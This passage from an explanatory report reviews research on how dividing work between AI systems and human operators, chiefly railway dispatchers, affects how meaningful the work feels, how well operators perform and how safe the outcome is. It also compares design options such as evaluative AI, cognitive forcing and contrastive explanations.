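But the solution leaves much of the firm's original problem unsolved. The firm wanted to use the knowledge in its old quotations, and the engineers still have to find it by hand. The team lists no supporting function for the analysis, but the AI could, for example, find the three most similar past projects for the engineer to read before writing the requirements. This might save time and keep the engineer's knowledge in use.

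The decision to drop AI was also based only on knowledge and learning. Zinsli and colleagues refer to Hamouche and colleagues' anchors for motivation but don't apply them in the example. Applying them might have supported the same decision, or the engineers might have said they would gladly give up collecting floor plans. The example illustrates a method for designing a sound role but doesn't show meaningfulness changing an allocation.

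### Criteria for teams and workload

The Job Characteristics Model covers jobs that people do more or less independently. A control room has several dispatchers, and software that improves one job may leave a colleague with the monitoring. KOMPASS, the method for complementary function allocation that Grote and colleagues published in 2000, also looks at the work of the whole group. It has criteria for three levels: the work system, such as a control room, each person's tasks, and the division of functions between people and machines. At the last level, designers examine four things:

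- process transparency, or whether people can understand what the technical process is doing
- dynamic coupling, or whether they can vary how closely the machine ties them to a time, place or procedure
- decision authority, or whether people or machines control the process
- flexibility, or whether people can change who does what as conditions change

Allocation A has a weakness that coupling shows more clearly than the five features do. The software sets the pace, because it produces a plan at 17:11 and the dispatcher has to respond by 17:17. Flexibility would let a dispatcher go back to predicting conflicts on a quiet night, for practice or interest.

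Workload is missing from the Job Characteristics Model too, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout* points out. Allocation B could score 150 and still exhaust a dispatcher who has to build plans for three disruptions at once. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, include such demands in one of five categories:

- stimulating work, with variety and problems to solve
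- mastery, which requires feedback and a clear role
- autonomy over decisions, timing and methods
- relational work, with support from colleagues and an effect on other people
- tolerable demands, without overload or conflicting roles

Task significance counts as relational here, as does contact with the people who benefit from the work. That would be a reason to let the dispatcher keep making some calls to stations, even though an engineer might automate them as routine.

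Designers have used SMART early in a real project. *SMART Work Design and Modern Sociotechnical Theory* (Oeij, Dhondt and Vaas, 2025) describes workshops in which future users and the people buying the technology assessed the planned crew of a military submarine. They found that some roles would make poor use of people's skills and that others would require too much passive monitoring. The project changed its staffing requirements as a result and reconsidered parts of the submarine's layout and technical specifications. This account, written by SMART's proponents, shows that ratings can influence a safety-critical design while it is still on paper. It ends before any crew had worked in the new roles, so it doesn't show whether their work improved.

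Oeij and colleagues also object that SMART describes good work but lacks rules for designing a process that produces it. The score and the anchors lack such rules too. A low rating for task identity shows the railway that dispatchers see only fragments of the work, but somebody still has to think of Allocation B.

### Who should rate, and when

Operators should have the main say in rating their own role. Before the new system exists, they can only predict what the work will be like, so a mixed team can rate each proposed role against the anchors. Zinsli and colleagues recommend including people who know the work, human factors specialists, and AI experts, who can say what is technically possible. Once dispatchers have worked in the role, their answers should count for more than the team's forecast.

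The railway also needs ratings from before the change, or it won't know whether a low score under Allocation A is new. The 1974 questionnaire has a short form that takes about ten minutes, so dispatchers could fill it in before the change and again several months afterwards. The delay matters because some of them might find approvals restful in the first week but pointless by the third month.

Hackman and Oldham recommend averaging the answers of at least five people in the same job, because one person's answers are not reliable enough to justify changing the job. They also advise collecting ratings from at least two sources, such as operators and supervisors, and finding out why the ratings differ. They warn that people can easily fake their answers. Dispatchers who fear for their jobs may rate the AI's effect on their work as worse than it is, and those who want to please management may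 rate it as better. Anonymity helps, but it is hard to ensure in a control room with four dispatchers. Several control rooms could pool their answers if the job is the same in each.

### How ratings mislead

Designers who rate a role themselves may rate it very differently from the people who do the work, even though designers know the new system best. In the 1974 data, observers who had watched each job for one or two hours rated autonomy at 3.8 on average, while employees rated it at 4.8. Supervisors rated significance at 6.1, employees at 5.6 and observers at 4.6. The average motivating potential score was 134 from supervisors' ratings, 121 from employees' and 100 from observers'. The three groups did not rate exactly the same jobs, which may explain some of the gap. But on the jobs that both had rated, supervisors and observers did not agree about which were more significant (correlation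 −0.14).

Observers' ratings of the different features were also more strongly correlated with one another than employees' ratings were. Hackman and Oldham took this as a sign that people close to a job are better at telling its features apart. A designer who finds Allocation A impressive may rate it highly on every feature.

Rating each task separately also causes errors. Under Allocation A, taking over when the software fails would rate high on almost every anchor, since it requires knowledge, problem solving and freedom to act. But if it happens twice a year, it does little to make the job meaningful, and a simple average of the dispatcher's tasks would count it as much as the approvals that fill every evening. Another error is to automate every task with a low rating. Logging the cause of a delay is dull, but it may be how dispatchers find out whether their estimates were right. Raters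 can avoid both errors by describing a whole quiet shift and a whole busy one, including the time each task takes, and rating those.

The anchors remain untested. Hamouche and colleagues state that their framework still needs empirical validation, and they are developing interview guides and observation protocols to do this. So nobody yet knows whether two teams would give the same role the same rating, or whether operators in a highly rated role find their work meaningful. The 1974 questionnaire has been tested more. Its developers revised it three times and tried it on more than 1,500 people, but none of their jobs involved modern AI.

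A railway can check some of this itself by having two teams rate Allocation A independently and later comparing their ratings with the dispatchers' answers about meaningfulness. If the teams disagree, the descriptions are too vague for that job. If the teams agree but the dispatchers' answers differ, the railway should go by the dispatchers' answers.

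## What experiments and surveys show about AI, meaningful work and safety

If a railway rates how meaningful its dispatchers' roles are, it learns which division of work is more meaningful, but not which is safer. Mussi and colleagues hope that meaningful roles will improve safety. For that to happen, the division of work has to affect how meaningful people find their work, meaningfulness has to improve effort or performance, and that improvement has to prevent dangerous errors. If a railway values meaningful work for its own sake, only the first of these has to be true.

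### One option or several

An experiment with simulated delivery drones comes close to testing the whole argument. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of strong wind or a low battery, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one. In the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. Participants with one option therefore only had to click on it, although they could also reject it. Their choice was much like the dispatcher's under Allocation A.

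After the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that their work was important and meaningful. The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model.

| Actions available | Flight 1 | Flight 5 | Flight 9 | Flight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Two | 5.08 | 5.32 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| Four | 4.96 | 5.15 | 5.27 | 5.22 |
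| Six | 5.27 | 5.36 | 5.43 | 5.38 |

People with one option found the task less and less meaningful, while ratings in the other groups held steady or rose slightly. The tenth drone crashed whatever participants did, so the last column partly reflects their reaction to the crash. The gap had already appeared by the ninth flight, though the difference between one option and two could have been due to chance at that point.

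The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. People with one option found the task less meaningful but had about as much fun as the others. For the railway, these results suggest that offering the dispatcher two workable plans might preserve much of the meaning that a single recommendation removes. The experiment can't show whether building plans, as in Allocation B, would add more meaning, because the participants didn't build anything.

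Experiments on writing have found similar effects. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* describes one in which 269 people did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Some worked without AI, some copied AI-generated text, and some wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Copying reduced people's sense of ownership of the text, their confidence that they could do the work without AI, and their sense that the work was meaningful.

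*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative piece with AI. In one, the AI came up with the ideas, outlined, drafted and edited, while people mostly confirmed or rejected its output. Those people were less satisfied with the work.

The experiments used short tasks, and the participants had not spent years learning to fly the drones. A dispatcher who has built plans for twenty years might mind losing that part of the job more than the participants did, or might mind less because the rest of the shift still contains plenty of other work. The experiments agree that the arrangement to worry about is one in which the person can only accept or refuse what the AI provides.

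### Judging imagined jobs

Much of the other evidence comes from people imagining a job instead of doing one. One example is Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's 2022 study, which Mussi and colleagues cite for the meaning-based criterion. People wanted to keep the meaningful tasks, and Ghosh and colleagues report that participants also tended to find working with another person more motivating and meaningful than working with an AI, whatever the task. Ghosh and colleagues also summarise a later study by Sadeghian and others, in which people saw more meaning in a job where the AI was a teammate and less where it was their superior.

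Under Allocation A, it isn't obvious which of these the AI is. The dispatcher is formally in charge, since no plan goes out without their approval. But the AI determines what the dispatcher looks at and when, and the dispatcher responds. Calling the software a "teammate" in the training material would not change this arrangement.

The largest of these experiments concerns a different use of AI, safety monitoring. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker and judge, among other things, how meaningful the worker found the job. They then read that the factory was introducing a system to spot hazards such as faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. The descriptions differed only in whether human supervisors, an AI, or supervisors with an AI did the monitoring.

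Respondents rated the job's meaningfulness 0.11 standard deviations lower with the AI than with human supervisors, or about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale. Nikolova expected that keeping human supervisors alongside the AI would soften the effect, but the drop was also 0.11 standard deviations in that group. Respondents thought all three systems would be equally effective, so doubts about the AI's effectiveness don't explain the lower ratings. They considered AI monitoring less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity.

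In this experiment the AI watches the worker, whereas the dispatcher makes decisions with an AI, so the figure of 0.11 is weak evidence about Allocations A and B. It would be more relevant if the railway also installed cameras to detect tired dispatchers. The respondents were also guessing how somebody else would feel. Their average age was about 55, and only about half of them were working. Still, the result for the mixed system is a useful warning, because designers often add a human to an AI system assuming this keeps the work human, and the respondents disagreed.

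People's expectations of AI also depend on their occupation. When Ghosh and colleagues asked 24 employees to imagine working with an AI of their choice, those in IT and health care expected to lose social standing because others would wrongly assume that the AI did most of the work. Waiters, cooks and bar staff expected to gain standing from working with advanced technology. Most of these service workers had never used AI, and the two who had tried ChatGPT rarely went back to it, so their answers are better evidence of what they hoped for than of what would happen.

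### People who already work with AI

Surveys of people in real jobs have had less gloomy results. Nikolova cites one by Soffia and colleagues (2024) of nearly 5,000 employees in the United Kingdom. Those with more exposure to AI software reported more autonomy, more meaningful work and better career prospects, but they also felt less secure in their jobs. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* suggests these benefits may be because AI takes over repetitive work and leaves employees more time for complicated problems and decisions.

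Another possible explanation is that employers give AI first to people whose jobs are already varied and independent, in which case the effects of those jobs would be wrongly attributed to the software. A survey that compares users with non-users at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Nikolova also cites research from Finland and Germany that found no large effects of AI on well-being at work, and her own earlier work, in which industrial robots reduced meaningfulness and autonomy among European workers. The effect of a technology seems to depend a good deal on the type of technology and what it takes over.

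*How is automation related to work characteristics and employee well-being?* (Tafvelin, Forsgren and Stenling, 2026) surveyed Swedish social workers who handled applications for financial aid, and compared 345 who had automated decision support with 1,083 who did not. Such software typically analyses an applicant's income, household and earlier benefits and produces a recommendation or preliminary assessment. The social worker generally makes the decision, so the work formally resembles Allocation A.

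| Feature of the job | Without decision support | With decision support | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy in decisions | 4.22 | 4.19 | No |
| Skill variety | 4.46 | 4.45 | No |
| Contact with clients | 4.01 | 3.89 | Yes |
| Support from others at work | 4.09 | 4.01 | Yes |
| Workload | 2.95 | 3.06 | Yes |
| Conflicting demands | 2.91 | 3.02 | Yes |

All six ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5. The groups also did not differ significantly in burnout or vigour (how energetic people felt at work).

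The social workers with decision support did not report less autonomy, although the drone experiment suggested that they would. One reason may be that their software recommends a decision, while the drone AI took the other options away. Another may be that the drone participants had nothing else to do, whereas a social worker also talks to applicants and deals with unusual circumstances. Recommendations are a small part of that job, but under Allocation A they would take up most of the dispatcher's evening. However, the survey did not measure meaningfulness itself, and the municipalities that bought the software may already have differed from the others.

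The loss of contact may matter more than these small differences suggest. Nikolova cites earlier research in which competence, autonomy and relatedness (good relationships with the people one works with and for) together explained 60% of the variation in how meaningful people found their work. Relatedness was the most important of the three. A railway that compared its options only by how much the dispatcher gets to decide could overlook the dispatcher's phone calls with crew leaders and station staff. If the software collected their reports and sent out the plan automatically, the dispatcher might keep every decision and still find the job less meaningful.

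Tafvelin and colleagues also mention a study in which air traffic controllers experienced more autonomy after automation arrived. Their work is much closer to a dispatcher's than work on assembly lines or slogans, so the study is a reason not to assume that automation in a control room always makes the work feel worse. How far the finding applies to dispatchers depends on which functions the automation took over. For example, controllers still decide how to resolve a conflict when a tool only warns them of it, but not when the tool also issues the solution.

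### Which tasks the AI takes over

Two analyses of the same group of American workers suggest that AI may not take over the tasks that people most want to lose. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. Workers more strongly associated creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks that AI could plausibly perform or speed up. They associated emotional awareness, meeting people and building relationships with the tasks that AI was less likely to affect.

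The researchers used patents to estimate what AI might do, so the result doesn't show how employers have used it. The result also covers mostly computer work. But it contradicts the usual promise that automation will remove the drudgery first.

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used the same workers' ratings to find out which tasks they wanted to hand over. The more pointless a task seemed, the more they wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in the wish to delegate, on a five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. Opinions of tasks can differ sharply within one job. One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording vital signs.

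The dispatcher's job has both kinds of task. Developing plans is inventive work that software can increasingly do, so a railway that automates whatever it can will probably start there. Dispatchers might happily give up the chore of logging the cause of each delay, but automating it would save the railway little money, so the railway may never make it a priority.

Automating the easy tasks can also make work less satisfying. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Waardenburg in an organisation that automated its simplest customer service requests. Employees found the remaining work more meaningful because it involved more emotional support, but they were less satisfied because the simple requests had let them "take a breather" between difficult conversations. A deferral rule that sends the dispatcher only the unusual disruptions could have the same effect. But Ghosh and colleagues also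 cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing this. Both effects could occur in the same job, since a dispatcher might be proud to get the hard cases and still be exhausted after several in one night.

### Meaning, effort and performance

Meaningful work can improve safety in the way Mussi and colleagues suggest only if it changes what people do, and few of the studies measure that. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* does, using a task about advertising slogans. It reports that people who believed an AI had written some slogans found the task 0.07 standard deviations less meaningful than people who believed humans had written them. The share who offered a slogan themselves was also 3.4 percentage points lower, a drop of about 13%, since only 26%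 of participants offered one.

The label reduced both how meaningful people found the task and how much effort they made, but this doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Participants may have thought that nobody needed their slogan if an AI could produce hundreds. Contributing was also voluntary, whereas a dispatcher has to deal with a fallen tree. Any loss of effort by a dispatcher would have to show up in less visible ways, such as not ringing the crew leader a second time.

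*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people in total. Participants did better on professional tasks when they worked with generative AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which they did alone. When they switched to working alone, they felt more in control, but they also felt more bored and had less intrinsic motivation, which is the wish to do something for its own sake.

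In the experiments, AI improved people's performance on the first task but left them less motivated for the second, so performance and motivation need not rise and fall together. This is awkward for a railway that wants its dispatchers to plan by hand for part of each shift to keep up their skills. After an hour with the software, planning by hand may feel slow and dull, even though the dispatcher has more control over it.

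The drone experiment offers a more direct test, because Faas and colleagues recorded whether each drone survived. Among participants who had at least two options, each additional point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale went with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. Meaningfulness had no such relationship with accuracy. People who found the task more meaningful took longer to decide, which might be a sign of care, but the difference was only about 0.07 seconds per point on decisions that took three to four seconds.

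Even the result for autonomy is hard to interpret, because good performance may have made people feel autonomous rather than the reverse. Participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two statements about autonomy was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". Someone who had just saved four drones would be more inclined to agree with it. In another study, which Faas and colleagues discuss, people whose AI support was always visible felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose whether to see it. Faas and colleagues suspect that those who could choose made too little use of advice that was mostly right.

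The writers in Hosanagar and Ahn's study are a better example of meaning and performance going together. Those who mostly confirmed or rejected the AI's output produced worse texts and were less satisfied. Both problems may have arisen because these writers contributed fewer ideas, without one causing the other. If so, raising their satisfaction in some other way would not have improved the texts, but giving them more of the work might have improved both the texts and their satisfaction.

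People's preferences for AI partners are an even poorer guide to performance. In the game described in *Human–AI collaboration*, people preferred partners that left them something meaningful to contribute and respected their intentions. A partner's productivity did not strongly predict whether people liked it. They disliked falling behind the AI more than they disliked being ahead of it. A dispatcher might likewise prefer software that plans slightly worse than they do.

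So the evidence that meaning improves performance is weak, which fits the correlation of only 0.13 between meaningfulness and managers' ratings in Hackman and Oldham's data. But these experiments may have been too short to detect an effect. Motivation is supposed to affect how long people sustain effort as well as how hard they try at first, and participants finished the drone study in about 40 minutes. The gap in meaningfulness grew over those ten flights, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have kept growing over months, or whether greater meaningfulness would eventually have improved accuracy.

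### From performance to safety

In this research, "safety" can mean the safety of workers or of the people affected by their work. The aim in Nikolova's imagined factory was to protect the worker, and research on job quality often counts injuries to employees. A machine operator who finds the work pointless and stops wearing goggles may lose an eye. A dispatcher who stops studying the plans endangers passengers rather than themselves, and a grid engineer who does the same may leave a hospital without electricity. Evidence that people in better jobs have fewer accidents would therefore not settle whether they make fewer mistakes that hurt others.

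The drone experiment concerns harm of the second kind, though only in simulation. Its result poses a problem for the safety argument, because the group that found its work least meaningful crashed the fewest drones. Participants with one option almost always made the right decision, because the AI had already made it. The groups with two, four and six options were less accurate, and the differences among those three could have been due to chance.

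That success depended on the AI never removing the right answer in the nine flights that counted. The invented railway's AI gets 92 of 1,000 disruptions wrong. If the software presented only one plan each time, dispatchers could do better than the AI only if they noticed its bad plans and had time to replace them. The drone participants could reject their single option but couldn't replace it, and they rejected it in only about 3% of decisions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether dispatchers who find approvals meaningless would also be worse at catching a bad plan, which is the most important question for Allocation A.

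In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found that, among the same participants, those with only one option felt less morally responsible for the final crash. They also felt they had contributed less to it and had known less about the situation. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six. The researchers warn designers not to exploit this by offering a sham choice, such as one good option and one that is obviously useless.

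The experiment did not test whether people who feel responsible check more carefully, and participants who felt fully responsible crashed more drones than those who didn't. However, a weak sense of responsibility is a problem in itself if the railway employs the dispatcher partly to answer for the plan.

Loss of autonomy can also affect safety by leading people to act in ways that designers do not foresee. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose main task had become entering information into an AI system and passing its decision on to applicants. Some began manipulating the information to get the decision they wanted. A dispatcher could similarly tell the software that the track will stay blocked for three hours when the crew leader expects two, to get a plan they prefer. Although that plan might be better, every other part of the system that relies on the estimate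 would be working with a false number.

The loan officers were not indifferent to their work, since people who had given up on the job would have just entered the correct figures. People who feel that their work matters can resist a system as well as pay attention to it, and whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether they are right. This evidence comes from real employees in a real job, unlike the evidence from most of the experiments, but it comes from a single bank-like setting where errors cause financial losses rather than deaths.

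Meaningful work might also improve safety by keeping people in the job. Nikolova cites research linking it to later retirement and participation in training. When a control room's most experienced dispatchers retire at 58 instead of 65, it loses the people who remember how an earlier storm was handled. The short experiments would miss this effect because it doesn't depend on anyone trying harder on a given evening. But the research covers workers in general, and dispatchers may retire early because of night shifts, whatever they think of the software.

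### How large the effect could be

None of these studies tracks whether changing the allocation of decisions changes the number of dangerous errors that dispatchers, controllers or grid engineers make. Such a study would be difficult because the effect could be small. If an allocation affects safety only through meaningfulness and then performance, the overall effect is the product of the strengths of the links, so one weak link is enough to make it small.

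Suppose Allocation B raises meaningfulness by half a standard deviation compared with Allocation A, an invented figure that is several times the effect Nikolova found. Suppose also that the correlation of 0.13 between meaningfulness and managers' ratings is entirely causal. Allocation B would then improve performance by 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065 standard deviations. A trial would need about 3,700 dispatchers under each allocation to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The effect on safety would probably be smaller still, because most differences in performance never lead to an accident.

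The true link may be stronger. With a correlation of 0.3, the improvement would be 0.15 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 700 dispatchers under each allocation. That is still far more than most railways could randomly assign to two versions of a job.

An allocation also affects errors in ways unrelated to meaningfulness. Under Allocation A, for example, the dispatcher has too little time to replace a bad plan, however worthwhile the work feels. These effects may be much larger than those of meaningfulness. A railway can look for them in a simulator by counting how many bad plans a few dozen dispatchers catch under each allocation. One session with newly trained dispatchers would not show how a year of pointless approvals affects their attention, so the railway would have to repeat the test with dispatchers who had done the job for a year.

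## Designing AI support that keeps the operator active

If dispatchers would find their role under Allocation A meaningless, the railway can try giving them a different kind of help before it sacrifices either performance or meaningfulness. Railways that adopt AI often start with recommendations. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot at a German railway infrastructure company. The company's software could already detect conflicts between trains, but dispatchers relied on experience to resolve them. The new assistant recommends what to do, particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts. Dispatchers also have the least time to check a recommendation in those situations.

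In 2021 Wäfler proposed a scale that helps in looking for alternatives. Unlike levels of automation, his levels describe how closely a person and a machine work together:

- Automate (level 0): the technology replaces the person, as when software logs the cause of each delay.
- Informate (level 1): the technology provides information and the person decides.
- Interact (level 2): they also influence each other. For example, the software learns from the dispatcher's corrections to its repair estimates and shows the dispatcher patterns in past repairs.
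- Collaborate (level 3): they coordinate their work and make decisions together.

Wäfler considered level 3 utopian, because machines could not yet coordinate their actions with people and because joint decisions require joint responsibility. Better software may solve the coordination problem, but a railway would still have to determine who is responsible for a joint decision that goes wrong.

Allocations A and B differ in who comes up with the plan, an important difference here that the scale can miss. Both can count as "informate" because the dispatcher makes the final decision in each.

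### Evidence about the dispatcher's own plan

Allocation B uses evaluative AI, as the heating firm did for planning. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, explains evaluative AI with two imaginary friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Their preference was based on a description and doesn't show which kind of help leads to better decisions.

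Miller's main argument is that a recommendation can lead people to fixate on it, which means looking for support for it without considering other ideas. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to support this way of working.

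At 17:11, for example, the dispatcher might start planning to divert the freight train, and by 17:15 the plan might cover all fourteen trains. The AI would then list the evidence: the diversion would free the remaining track for eleven minutes, but the freight driver would exceed the permitted working hours. The dispatcher, who knows that a relief driver is waiting at the next station, would confirm this by phone and keep the plan.

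Without a relief driver, the dispatcher would have had about a minute left, too little to build another plan. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore their options. The dispatcher barely has that time, though an air traffic supervisor preparing for a military exercise may.

One remedy is for the software to narrow the options without recommending one. In Miller's example, software for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor decides which to investigate. Rescheduling software could similarly outline three workable plans at 17:11. The dispatcher would do less of the planning but could compare the plans before 17:17.

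### What happens when people get evidence instead of advice

Three experiments have compared this approach with recommendations. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated how likely it was that someone earned more than the median income. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. None of the tasks required professional expertise.

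| Experiment | AI right | Time with recommendation | Time with evidence only | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 50% | 17.9 minutes in total | 18.1 minutes in total | Better with evidence |
| Kornowicz | 75% | 41 seconds per decision | 52 seconds per decision | No significant difference |
| Benk and Miller | 70% | 29 seconds per decision | 49 seconds per decision | No significant difference |

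The one result in favour of showing only the evidence comes from the experiment with the least reliable AI. When the AI was wrong, 74% of decisions matched its answer if people saw a recommendation, compared with 53% if they saw only the evidence for each price range. But when the AI was right, people chose a different answer more often if they saw only the evidence (24%) than if they saw a recommendation (18%).

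Suppose dispatchers behaved in the same way with the invented railway's AI, which gets 92 of 1,000 disruptions wrong. Replacing recommendations with evidence would prevent at most 19 errors among those 92 cases and cause about 60 among the other 908. It could prevent as many errors as it caused only if the AI were wrong in at least about a quarter of cases. Dispatchers might behave differently, because they know more about trains than most people know about house prices, and they might learn to rely more on an AI that was usually right. Still, the calculation shows why a result obtained with an AI that is wrong half the time can't justify Allocation B for a much more accurate one.

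Evidence can also mislead. For one house, the correct answer was the high price, but the evidence clearly favoured medium, and everyone who saw it in this form chose medium.

People may also ignore the evidence, a risk that Miller acknowledged. In Kornowicz's experiment, participants had to click to see the evidence, and only 57 of 91 opened the evidence on both sides every time. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. They may therefore have relied on the AI for some of their thinking even though it recommended nothing. A dispatcher who has spent four minutes on a plan may be especially reluctant to open a list of its faults, so the software should show the evidence against the plan without requiring a click.

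### How much evidence is enough

Benk and Miller looked for an effect that accuracy alone can hide. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. For a dispatcher judging plans, let H be the share of workable plans accepted and F the share of unworkable plans accepted. Then:

*sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)*

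*threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]*

Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A dispatcher who accepts 84% of workable plans and 16% of unworkable ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a threshold of about 0. If the dispatcher became less demanding and accepted 93% and 31%, the sensitivity would still be about 2, but the threshold would fall to about −0.5. The dispatcher would reject fewer workable plans but accept nearly twice as many unworkable ones.

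In the experiment, recommendations lowered people's thresholds, while evidence without a recommendation kept thresholds about the same as without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds did not differ from other people's.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, though. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and those with recommendations were less reluctant but still cautious. The change matters when one type of error does much more harm than the other. On a power grid, accepting a plan that overloads a line may be far worse than rejecting a good one, so an operator has more reason to worry about a lower threshold.

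### Thinking before seeing the advice

An older approach keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants either had to ask for the AI's advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. For each pictured meal, they picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

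| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first helped on meals where the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI, and their overall results did not improve. Participants also found these versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A railway that chose the design its dispatchers liked best could therefore end up with the one that makes them least careful.

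This approach would require little change to Allocation A. Before the plan appears, the dispatcher could be required to choose between holding the freight train and diverting it, which takes a few seconds. An enforced 30-second wait is harder to justify when the deadline is seven minutes away. In either version, the dispatcher thinks about the problem but still doesn't build a plan, so the role would probably rate only slightly better.

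### Explanations that build skill

A recommendation can also teach people if its explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. Ordinary explanations gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations compared it with the choice a second model predicted most people would make.

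An ordinary explanation might give the dispatcher a list of four advantages of diverting the freight train. A contrastive one might read, "Most dispatchers would hold this train at the junction, but it is 60 metres too long for the siding." The contrastive explanation is shorter and gives the dispatcher something to remember next time.

After 14 decisions with their form of support, participants made five more without AI. Those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% among people who had never had AI. While using the AI, the two explanation groups were about equally accurate (56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones). Both groups also followed wrong advice 58% of the time, so contrastive explanations built skill without making people better at catching the AI's errors.

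In another version, where participants chose first and the AI then explained why its own choice was better, they learned about as much as people who saw the comparison before deciding, but felt less competent and less free to choose. Buçinca and colleagues had expected that people might see an AI that comments on every decision as a micromanager. Allocation B carries the same risk if the evidence usually counts against the dispatcher's plan. Some dispatchers may respond by defending their first idea, which is the fixation that evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

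How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. A railway therefore can't use dispatchers' confidence to tell whether the software is preserving their skills. The experiment covered only one session, so it doesn't show whether such explanations would prevent deskilling over several years.

### Small AI functions that the dispatcher directs

Dettling and colleagues call the small AI functions of Allocation C "primitives", a term they take from Wahde and Virgolin. Each must be simple enough for the dispatcher to understand.

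Designers have to decide where one function ends and the next begins. The researchers propose three criteria, each with two or three indicators that designers rate low, medium or high. The table applies the criteria to the researchers' two example railway tasks and adds some of the reasons.

| Criterion | Requirement | "Select the best rerouting strategy" | "Identify trains affected by the disruption" |
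|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | The name makes clear what the function is for and what it deals with | "Best" could mean fastest, cheapest or fairest | Dispatchers need this list before they can plan |
| Process transparency | It performs one type of action, and people can name the inputs | It mixes inventing, comparing and choosing | It checks which planned routes cross the blocked stretch in a given period |
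| Granularity | It is a complete step that combines easily with others and doesn't overload people | It contains most of the dispatcher's job | It starts with a place and a period and ends with a list |

Identifying the affected trains is a suitable function for the software because a dispatcher can state the rule and check the list against the timetable. Selecting the best strategy is too broad, since it hides several actions and value judgments inside one function. If the software did all of this, the dispatcher would be back to approving its answer.

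To find such functions, designers start with the most detailed subtasks in the hierarchical task analysis. If a subtask fails a criterion, they move up a level and rate the larger task that contains it. For example, "look up the route of one train" is too small to be useful, so they move up to "identify trains affected", which meets the criteria.

Moving up to a larger task helps when a subtask is unsuitable because it is too small, but not when it is unsuitable for another reason. For example, weighing a missed connection against a late freight train is unsuitable because people disagree about the priorities. Any larger task that includes this decision has the same problem, which is a good reason to leave the judgment to the dispatcher.

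Some black boxes may also meet the criteria. Software that estimates repair times has a clear purpose, performs one type of action and uses inputs that people can name, so it could rate well even if it learned from thousands of repairs and nobody could explain how it arrived at "two hours". The dispatcher can at least compare that estimate with the crew leader's, which is easier than checking a complete plan.

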